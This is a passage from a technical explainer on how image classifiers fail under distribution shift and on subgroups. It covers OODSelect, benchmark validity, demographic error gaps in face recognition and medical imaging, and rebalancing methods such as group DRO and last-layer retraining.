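Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels. Many studies avoid this by testing on a second dataset from another source and reporting a single accuracy for it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how well in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy on the second dataset. They used more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and varied the architecture, the settings and the amount of training data. They trained each model on one distribution, then tested it on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a different one.

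They then plotted the two accuracies against each other on a *probit* scale, which converts each accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% about 2. On this scale the models fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set built to resemble the original, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy (R² = 0.997). R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a similar reproduction, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

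The line usually lies below the diagonal, so accuracy falls on the new data, but the ranking of models hardly changes. This is surprising if networks rely on shortcuts, because in the two-cue example the classifier that followed the background beat the shape-only one on data like the sample but did far worse when the background was misleading. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training methods on seven datasets that each combine several sources, and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best of the methods designed for such shifts. Many researchers took findings like these as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

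Researchers have proposed other explanations for the line. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each test image by how much a model confuses its class with others, and finds that out-of-distribution datasets contain more high-confusion images. If a test set differed only in having more of these harder images, every model's score would fall without changing the models' ranking. Mania and Sra also assume that a weaker model seldom gets an image right when a stronger one gets it wrong, according to the summary in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022).

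That condition can fail, and Miller and colleagues had already found an exception in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for tumour detection. Its test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

Teney and colleagues examined this spread using ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They froze the encoders and retrained each network's final linear layer 100 times, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes over the data. Within almost every network, the classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy were less accurate at the new hospital. The trend was much clearer when they added a penalty that made the classifiers rely on different features from one another.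 Accuracy at the new hospital then rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and fell beyond it. The downward trend disappeared when they kept only the classifiers from ordinary training with ten passes and pooled all the networks in one plot. An earlier study that sampled models in a similar way had reported no trade-off.

In this experiment, ordinary training covered only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy, so its downward trend is sometimes visible only on enlarged plots. Because the penalty produces classifiers that ordinary training would seldom reach, the experiment proves that a trade-off exists but doesn't show that it is common or large. Teney and colleagues also used standard training methods on five more datasets and found inverse correlations of varying strength on four. On Waterbirds, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at different points in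 training, which makes it harder to choose a model when nobody has labelled the groups. This mismatch is unsurprising because the dataset's makers built the shortcut into it.

### OODSelect

A line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on a whole shifted test set can also hide an opposite trend in part of that set. Suppose that classifier A scores 90% in-distribution and classifier B scores 80%, and that the shifted test set has 1,000 images. On 600 of them A scores 70% and B scores 75%, while on the other 400 A scores 95% and B scores 60%. A is more accurate overall, at 80% to B's 69%, although B is more accurate on the group of 600.

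Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. Their procedure, OODSelect, needs no group labels:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the in-distribution data, and measure the in-distribution accuracy of each.
2. Record, for every model and every out-of-distribution image, whether the model classifies the image correctly.
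3. Choose a subset size S and give each image a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S.
4. Compute the correlation for models that played no part in the selection. The procedure uses 60% of the models to select images, 20% to choose among settings and 20% for this last test.

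The table lists the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for an inverse trend. The correlations are Pearson correlations of probit-scaled accuracies.

| Out-of-distribution data | Models | All images | Largest subset | Correlation, all | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 |
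| PACS, sketches of objects | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife at a new camera | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 |
| CivilComments (online comments, not images) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 |

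On the X-rays, where the classifier must decide whether an image shows any abnormality, models that scored higher on the usual test did worse on more than three-quarters of the new images. The remaining images were enough to make the correlation between usual test scores and performance on all the new images strongly positive.

The results are less secure for two of the datasets. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. It is still negative for the X-rays (−0.32), but it is positive for the PACS subset (+0.35) and hospital 5 (+0.28), so the inverse trend in those two subsets seems to depend on unusual models. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not change their findings, which holds for the X-rays but not for every row of the table.

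Any search over thousands of images will find some with odd properties, so the result needs controls. Random subsets of moderate size kept the positive correlation. Correlations were mostly near zero on the images that models misclassified most often, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones. The inverse trend was weaker but still present when the models used for selection and those used for testing came from different architecture families.

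The evidence that the subsets are coherent is more mixed. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. In the wildlife camera data, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images left out looked more like the training data, with centred animals in daylight. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selected images carried the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the whole set, a modest difference. A shortcut is also not the only possible cause of an inverse trend. The X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that had learned one hospital's guidelines well could lose accuracy where another hospital labels the same condition differently. The control with the most misclassified images is stronger evidence against random label errors than against systematic differences like this one.

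The search requires up to 4,200 models for one dataset, but Salaudeen and colleagues released the subsets so that others can test on them directly. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT IMES article, adds that a hospital that finds a failing subset can use it to improve its own model.

### Finding failing subgroups by clustering errors

Most developers have only one classifier. They can look for unlabelled subgroups by passing held-out images through an encoder, grouping nearby vectors of the same class into clusters, and computing the classifier's error rate in each cluster. A person then checks what the images in the clusters with the highest error rates have in common. In the Waterbirds dataset, a high error rate in a cluster of waterbirds in front of bamboo would suggest that the background is causing the errors. *ExMap* instead clusters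 maps showing which image regions influenced each prediction.

Chance alone can produce clusters that look like weak subgroups. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 10% of 3,000 images, with no weak subgroup, and that a developer divides the images into 50 clusters of 60. Each cluster has a 3.4% chance of containing 11 or more errors, an error rate of at least 18%, so the developer will find at least one such cluster about 82% of the time. If one of the 50 clusters is instead a real subgroup with a true error rate of 30%, the same threshold will almost certainly flag it, but it will also flag 1.7 of the others on average, so more than 60% of the flagged clusters will be false alarms. Testing each flagged cluster on new images reveals most false alarms, because their error rates usually fall back to about 10%. This check is even more necessary when the developer clusters on the errors themselves,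 because the clusters then fit chance patterns in the sample.

A search can also miss a real subgroup. If the encoder arranges images by the bird's pose, waterbirds on land will be spread over many clusters and raise the error rate of each only slightly. Salaudeen and colleagues had a similar problem when they selected the images farthest from the training data in the vector space of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The two accuracies were often still positively correlated on those images, so selecting by distance missed the failures that OODSelect found.

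Identifying what the images have in common is another source of error. In the same study, language and vision models generated descriptions of the selected images, including "extreme weather conditions" for a set of sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for a set of photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers judged this method inconsistent.

Some training methods infer groups from the behaviour of an ordinary network, without human input, then train again using those groups. Joshi and colleagues tested three of them on two versions of SpuCoSun, one with a spurious feature that networks learn very early and one with a feature they learn later. They conclude that such methods work poorly when networks learn the feature later, presumably because the network's early mistakes no longer identify the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy was lower in that version for JTT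 (55.8% against 63.5%) and SPARE (62.2% against 66.3%). It was slightly higher for EIIL (65.9% against 64.4%), but that difference is well within the variation between training runs. Results from two of three methods are weak evidence for a general rule, and final accuracy only indirectly measures how many images a method put in the wrong group.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

Even with labelled groups and large test sets, a method that scores well on one benchmark may not score well on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for 22 methods. Waterbirds scores correlated only mildly with CelebA scores and negatively with NICO++ scores. DFR, the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues, ranked first on Waterbirds but second to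 last on NICO++.

Bell and colleagues proposed that a valid benchmark should meet three requirements. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how far the spurious correlation makes the task harder:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst test group | reweighted model) / P(the same labels | ERM model) ]

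Both models have the same architecture, but the reweighted one gives images from small groups more weight in training. A large K means discouraging the shortcut greatly improves performance on the worst group. By contrast, mutual information between attribute and class measures only how often they occur together, not whether a network can easily learn either of them.

K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It was also 1.32 for Citybirds, which is reassuring because Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. ImageNetBG met none of the requirements, since the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 points. MultiNLI failed the requirement to agree with similar benchmarks. For NICO++, K was −0.47, so reweighting made the worst group's labels less likely. Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore disagree partly because they test different abilities.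 NICO++ depends more on combinations missing from training than on a shortcut.

The study's practical advice is to compute K for a new dataset and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight test datasets, this did at least as well as choosing the method with the best average, whether over all benchmarks or only the valid ones. Many of the gains were small. On Waterbirds the three approaches gave 86.7%, 84.8% and 85.6%, and sampling error in a 642-image group could easily account for the differences. On MetaShift, a set of indoor and outdoor cats and dogs, the method chosen from the closest benchmark scored 72.3%, while another choice would have given 80.0%. The ranking of methods on a single benchmark isn't stable either. In the study's own runs, LISA, which trains on blends of images, did best on Waterbirds instead of DFR. Tuning may explain part of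 this, since Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that a benchmark where accuracy on the line holds does not contain the harmful shifts it is supposed to test. If so, ERM's strong performance on such benchmarks is little evidence that it is robust to shortcuts. However, the OODSelect results suggest that parts of these benchmarks do contain harmful shifts, even where results on the full test set hide them.

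Test results can also depend on spurious features of the test images. Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, made small changes to the images in tests of gender bias, such as masking 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background. These changes shifted bias scores by up to 43% for variants of CLIP and by up to 175% for models that generate text about images. The researchers recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it shifts under such changes.

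## Subgroup gaps in face, skin and chest X-ray classifiers

The groups in Waterbirds are pairings of bird and background that researchers chose in advance. When a classifier is used on images of people, the groups that matter may differ in sex, age, skin tone or birthplace. An auditor can check for gaps by running the finished product on labelled images and comparing its error rates across these groups. The auditor doesn't need access to the training sample to find a gap, but can seldom explain the gap without it.

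### Classifying gender from faces

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested products that label a face as a man's or a woman's. It first examined two existing collections of test faces, IJB-A and Adience, and found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin. Such a test set can hide high error rates for darker-skinned people. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of lighter-skinned and 30% of darker-skinned people would have an error rate of 5.0% on a set with Adience's proportions, but 15.5% on an evenly split one.

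*Gender Shades* tested three commercial classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a balanced set of 1,270 people assembled for the study. The faces were grouped by gender and by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale that dermatologists use. Error rates were as high as 34.7% on darker-skinned women and as low as 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% interval around 34.7% would be about five percentage points either way, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

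The three vendors, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, all released updates within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women then fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, according to a summary of Raji and Buolamwini's re-audit, *Actionable Auditing*. *Actionable Auditing* also covered two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's classifier was wrong on 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's on 22.50%, compared with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%.

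The quick improvement is good evidence that the earlier error rate on darker-skinned women's faces was avoidable, but weaker evidence that a shortage of training images caused the errors. IJB-A and Adience, which are skewed, are test collections rather than the vendors' own training samples, and a vendor can change its model, training photographs and decision threshold in one update. The re-audit also used the same benchmark as the first audit, so vendors could have improved on faces like those of the parliamentarians without improving as much on other photographs.

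### False matches in face recognition

Face recognition, unlike gender classification, computes a similarity score for two photographs and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a *false positive* is a match between two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

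The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of face recognition algorithms in 2019, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It found that false negative rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

Newer results still show large differences. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of one-to-many search, in which an algorithm looks for one face in a gallery of enrolled people. The gallery holds 727,975 border-crossing photographs of 349,746 adults. The searches use 858,098 better-quality photographs from visa-style applications. NIST divides people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth, which stand in for ethnicity. For each algorithm, it sets one threshold so that 0.2% of searches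 for East European women who are not in the gallery return a false match.

In NIST's examples, the false-positive rate reached about 200 times that baseline for East Asian women, or roughly 40% of searches, and about 19 times the baseline for West African women. But one algorithm kept every group's rate within three times the baseline, so a large gap is not inevitable.

Part of these differences comes from the gallery. A woman from East Asia is compared with 94,115 enrolled women from her region, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. Dividing each rate by the number of people enrolled from the same group gives a rough rate per comparison:

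| Women born in | Enrolled in gallery | False positives per search, relative to East Europe | Per comparison, relative to East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | about 200 | about 60 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | about 19 | about 50 |

The adjustment shrinks the first gap and enlarges the second. Having more members in the gallery raises a group's false positives, whereas having more in the training sample should lower them, so "underrepresented" is ambiguous unless the collection is specified. The division leaves out matches between groups, which are rare here because NIST chose widely separated regions. It also fails for algorithms that do not search by making separate comparisons.

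One-to-one comparisons avoid the gallery problem. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST researcher Grother (2026) gives results for one algorithm from 2023 at a single threshold. It falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but only 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. When the algorithm searches a list, the chance of a false match grows with the list's length. If comparisons were independent, a Nigerian woman over 65 would have a 75% chance of falsely matching someone on a watchlist of 100 women of the same age and origin. For a Polish man aged 20 to 35 and a watchlist of 100 similar men, the chance would be 0.6%.

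These are extreme groups, and an average over all women or all Africans would not show how high the rate gets. Age also matters. The same algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or younger.

Such errors have affected people outside laboratories. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, and noted higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes this case and counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after face recognition matches in the United States as of March 2026. Wrongful arrests also depend on investigators accepting the matches, and the count can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many searches the police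 ran or how many mistakes went unrecorded.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that demographic gaps in age estimation, a separate task, were falling among the newest algorithms in one update of NIST's tests.

### Skin lesions

Subgroup gaps are harder to measure in skin classifiers because most image collections do not record skin tone. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites an assessment in which only 2.1% of images had a skin-type label. Daneshjou and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with the Diverse Dermatology Images set, which covers varied skin tones and has diagnoses confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. According to the summary in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, classifiers did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and fine-tuning (further training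 on targeted images) reduced the gap.

The fine-tuning result suggests that more suitable examples help, but it does not show what the original training data lacked. If the extra images come from the same collection as the test images, the classifier also learns that collection's cameras, framing and mix of diseases. A researcher could separate these effects by fine-tuning one copy of the classifier on images of darker skin and another on the same number of images of lighter skin from that collection, then comparing how much each reduces the gap.

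*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that pooled AUROC was 0.07 lower for darker skin. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gap means that the classifiers put about seven more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order for darker skin.

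The meta-analysis attributes the gap mainly to imbalanced training data, but it also found that performance was best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphone photographs. If a larger share of the images of darker skin came from smartphones, the setting would explain part of the 0.07 gap. Performance can fall much further for reasons unrelated to skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites an analysis of a 2019 skin-imaging competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its mean accuracy over the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data chosen to reflect clinical variety.

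The Fitzpatrick scale is a further source of error. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the scale's designers did not intend it as a general measure of skin tone, and that other researchers question how valid and repeatable it is for audits. Random mistakes in assigning skin types usually make a gap look smaller. If a classifier is right on 90% of images of lighter skin and 80% of images of darker skin, but a fifth of the images in each labelled group belong to the other, the audit would measure 88% and 82%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. The same caution applies to Gender Shades, though the gap it measured was so large that such mistakes could hardly have created it.

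### Chest X-rays and the hospital as a shortcut

Chest X-ray classifiers can learn to rely on which hospital an image came from instead of signs of disease in the patient. Zech et al. (2018) found that a pneumonia classifier recognised the source hospital, which helps predict pneumonia when hospitals have different pneumonia rates.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images from each of two hospitals, and that 30% of patients at the first have pneumonia but only 1% at the second. A classifier that ignores the lungs and gives all images from the first hospital one score and all images from the second a lower score gets an AUROC of 0.78 on the combined set. Within either hospital its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Calculating AUROC separately for each hospital exposes the shortcut, as does testing at a hospital that contributed no training images.

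*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reviews studies of two large X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. These studies repeatedly found that classifiers' *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients they flag, differed across subgroups. A classifier misses disease more often in subgroups where its sensitivity is lower.

The same review covers foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks. Their larger training samples have not removed subgroup gaps. Evaluations found that the gaps could widen for combinations of attributes, including among Black female patients. Gaps for such combinations are also the hardest to measure. If Black women make up 8% of a test set of 5,000 images and 5% of them have the disease, only 20 images are left for estimating sensitivity. At a true sensitivity of 80%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about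 18 percentage points either way.

The review also reports that a network's features can strongly encode demographic information even when nobody supplies it as an input. Deleting a patient's sex or race from the record therefore will not keep that information from the classifier, although its presence in the features does not by itself prove that the classifier uses it for diagnosis.

Developers can train or adjust a classifier until its error rates are similar across groups, but Yang and co-authors reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that models made fair at one site may not stay fair at another. In an invented example, a developer sets a separate threshold for each of two groups, one standard deviation below the average score of that group's ill patients. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the classifier misses 16% of ill patients in both groups. At a second hospital, different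 equipment lowers the second group's scores by half a standard deviation, so the unchanged classifier misses 31% of ill patients in that group and still misses 16% in the first. A fairness check at the original hospital would not have revealed this problem, so error rates need to be measured by group at each new site.

### Separating the causes of a gap

A classifier might do worse on some groups of people because it was trained on too few images of them. Poorer photographs, wrong labels and a different mix of diseases can also produce a gap, and adding images of the affected group may not remove it.

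The causes of subgroup gaps are easiest to separate in face recognition. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links false negatives strongly to image quality. Bad lighting may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall and very short people at an awkward angle. Better photography would reduce these errors whatever the training sample contained. False positive rates differ between groups even in well-lit frontal portraits, so poor photography cannot be the main cause of those differences in NIST's tests. NIST suggests that underrepresentation in training can explain them, and in its 2025 account it adds that developers do not train algorithms to equalise false positives across groups.

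This separation is incomplete. Grother shows that very low-resolution images can also produce false matches, and NIST accepts that poor photographs may widen or narrow the demographic gap, depending on the algorithm. NIST also treats the algorithms as black boxes, so it can only infer how they were trained.

Classifiers developed in other parts of the world give some support to that inference. Grother reports that some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces. In dermatology, *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* mentions an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian skin that did poorly on lesions of White American patients. This pattern would be difficult to explain if darker skin or East Asian faces were harder for any classifier. But the classifiers being compared also come from different developers, and in the skin example the clinics and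 cameras probably differ too, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the number of training images.

Wrong disease labels can create an apparent gap between groups for which the classifier works equally well. Suppose that it flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both of two groups, each with 100 ill patients among 1,000. In the second group, annotators have also marked 50 healthy patients as ill. The classifier flags 90 of the truly ill and 5 of the wrongly marked, so its measured sensitivity is 95 out of 150, or 63%, compared with 90% in the first group. Training on more labels of the same quality could teach the classifier to reproduce the annotators' errors. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* lists label noise and demographic imbalance among the known faults of widely used X-ray collections. A more reliable standard, such as the tissue examinations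 behind the Diverse Dermatology Images set, is needed to distinguish a real gap from one created by wrong labels.

Precision depends on how common the disease is in a group. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 50% in a group where 10% of people are ill, but only 16% where 2% are ill. Sensitivity and AUROC do not depend directly on the disease rate, but they do depend on which diseases are present and how advanced they are.

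Suppose a skin classifier is right on 80% of common conditions and 50% of uncommon ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. If uncommon conditions make up 20% of the images of lighter skin and 50% of those of darker skin, its accuracy will be 74% on lighter skin and 65% on darker skin. This is a practical concern because classifiers did worse on both darker skin and uncommon diseases. Comparing skin tones within each diagnosis would remove the effect of the different mix of conditions, but leave fewer images for each comparison.

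Holding the number of images constant tests the shortage explanation more directly. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* does this for skin. It compares a model trained on Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3 with one trained on types 4 and 5, using equal numbers of images and the same diseases, to test whether the second distinguishes those diseases less well. Any remaining gap cannot come from a difference in image counts or from the choice of diseases. It could still come from poorer photographs, less reliable diagnoses or signs of disease that are harder to see on darker skin. Because each skin group has its own model, the design also does not test how a shared classifier is affected when the majority group contributes most of the training loss.

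Equal numbers of images do not guarantee equal variety either. A thousand photographs from one clinic may show fewer of the forms a disease takes than a thousand from twenty clinics. The analysis of geometric skew showed why a classifier needs difficult examples as well as easy ones. Rebalancing a sample can help with a shortage of examples, but it cannot correct a wrong diagnosis or restore detail that an underexposed photograph never recorded.

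## Rebalancing the training sample

ERM neglects small groups, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, so many training methods against shortcuts make these groups count for more. The simplest of these methods need a group label for every training image, which requires someone to have recorded the background as well as the bird.

### Equal weights and equal numbers

*Reweighting* multiplies the loss on each image by a factor that is larger for rare groups. If group g has n_g training images, the loss on Waterbirds becomes

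(1/4) Σ_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

so each of the four groups has a quarter of the total weight. Compared with ERM, a waterbird on land counts 21.4 times as much and a landbird on land about a third as much. In the two-cue example, equal group weights would reduce the weight of the background from 2.94 to 0, since the background would then match the class only half the time.

*Resampling* has the same effect on average. It draws from each group equally often, so in 4,795 draws each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land appears about 21 times. *Subsampling* instead discards images until every group is as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds, that would leave 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set.

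Subsampling discards data, but it can remove a bias that reweighting leaves in place. A network large enough to fit every training image can bring all the losses close to zero, and multiplying a loss of almost zero by 21 changes little. On separable data, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin rule, which depends on which images are in the sample and not on their weights. If training runs long enough, a geometric skew therefore survives reweighting, whereas subsampling removes many of the awkward majority birds that caused it. This fits the finding of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues that large networks did badly on the worst group even when every group had equal weight. Stopping early or penalising large network weights keeps a network away from the max-margin rule, which is one reason these settings matter so much here.

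### Group DRO

Equal weights assume that every group needs the same amount of attention, although a small group can be easy and a large one hard. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, sets the weights from the losses instead. It looks for the parameters that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

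θ_DRO = argmin_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Yang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible mixture of groups in the test data. A weighted average of group losses is largest when the group with the highest loss has all the weight.

Jumping to the worst group at every step would make training erratic, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes it gradually. At each step it

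1. computes the current loss L_g of each group,
2. multiplies each weight by exp(η L_g), where η is the step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one,
3. updates the network to reduce the weighted loss Σ_g q_g L_g.

Suppose that the weights start out equal and that η is 1:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
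| Landbirds on water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.46 | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4.48 | 0.48 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.13 |

The four exponentials add up to 9.27, so the new weight for waterbirds on land is 4.48/9.27 = 0.48. That group now supplies 72% of the weighted loss, compared with 10% under ERM with the same four losses. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise its weight to 0.70. Normally the network's update lowers the loss of the heavily weighted group, and the weight then shifts towards whichever group now has the highest loss. In practice η is usually far below 1, so these shifts take many steps.

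Memorisation weakens group DRO too. Once a network fits every training image, all four losses are close to zero, so all four factors are close to 1 and the group weights stop changing. The subtitle of the original paper, "On the Importance of Regularization for Worst-Case Generalization", refers to this problem.

It is doubtful that the adaptive weights are worth having. Joshi and colleagues compared group DRO with *group balancing*, which only draws equally from every group, and tuned both with equal care. Balancing gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.1% against 85.7%) and on three other datasets. They write that it did better on all of their datasets, but their figures for CelebA show group DRO ahead (89.4% against 88.6%). They suspect that frequent changes in the weights make optimisation harder. On SpuCoSun, where each class has three minority groups of equal size, group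 DRO ended training with very different weights for those three groups, which probably led the network to overfit one of them. This can't happen within a class on Waterbirds or CelebA, where each class has only one minority group.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network trained by ERM had stored nothing about birds except their backgrounds, no reweighting of its final layer could help. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson built a method on the opposite assumption. Their *deep feature reweighting* (DFR) has three steps:

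1. Train a network on the skewed sample by ERM.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the final linear layer.
3. Fit a new linear layer to the frozen features of a small set in which all groups are equally large.

In tests by Joshi and colleagues, DFR scored 90.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 80.1% for ERM. DFR retrains only a linear layer on top of frozen features, so those features must already contain enough information about the bird to separate the classes on an unusual background.

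Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct check in *Let Samples Speak*, which tests their own method, NSF. They froze an ERM encoder and refitted only the final layer, using images drawn equally from the majority and minority groups that NSF had identified. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.9%, so the ERM network had failed mainly because of how its last layer weighted the features. The result is weaker evidence about where the features came from. The encoder had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so training on Waterbirds may only have preserved features learned in pretraining.

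DFR also has a data advantage that is often not apparent in comparisons with other methods. It normally takes its balanced set from the validation images, which developers set aside for choosing settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes the Waterbirds validation set as balanced across groups. If its classes are as unequal as those of the test set, its 1,199 images include about 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training sample contains.

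### Gains under each kind of shift

DFR succeeded on Waterbirds, but retraining the last layer may not be enough on other datasets. The broadest test of this is SubpopBench, a benchmark Yang and colleagues published in 2023. It covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds, training more than 10,000 models. SubpopBench predates the newest methods, so it now serves as a historical baseline.

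The benchmark's main results are for the setting where neither the training nor the validation data has group labels. In this setting, methods designed for groups use classes instead. The benchmark's 73.1% for group DRO on Waterbirds therefore comes from reweighting two classes, and is weak evidence of how group DRO performs with four labelled groups.

Yang and colleagues also divided each network into its encoder and its final classifier, and trained each part either in the ordinary way or with rebalanced data. The changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, were:

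| Kind of shift | Encoder rebalanced | Classifier rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first two rows are consistent with the evidence from DFR. When a biased sample leads the classifier to overrate a background or a common class, the features are good enough, and fitting new weights to them corrects most of the error. A classifier trained on few pictures taken at dusk has a different problem, because its encoder may never have learned to pick out a bird in poor light. The 1.1-point gain from rebalancing the encoder suggests this, though it is small and averaged over only a few datasets. Nothing helped with unseen attributes, although some individual results look better. One method that reweights the classifier scored 33.1% on Living17, compared with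 27.7% for ERM, but that test set has only about 100 images per class, so each score has a standard error of four to five points.

Balancing the classes alone can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Drawing equally from both classes raised it from 41.7% to 74.3% on the CheXpert X-rays and from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds. Balancing the classes in Waterbirds doubles the share of waterbirds on land, but the background still matches the class in 95% of images, so it remains as useful a shortcut as before.

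All of these gains come with a loss of precision. Yang and colleagues found that, across their models, the lowest precision fell roughly linearly as worst-group accuracy rose.

### Guessing which images are in the minority

Background labels are expensive, and for many datasets nobody knows which attribute to label. Several methods therefore estimate which training images belong to minority groups and rebalance the sample accordingly.

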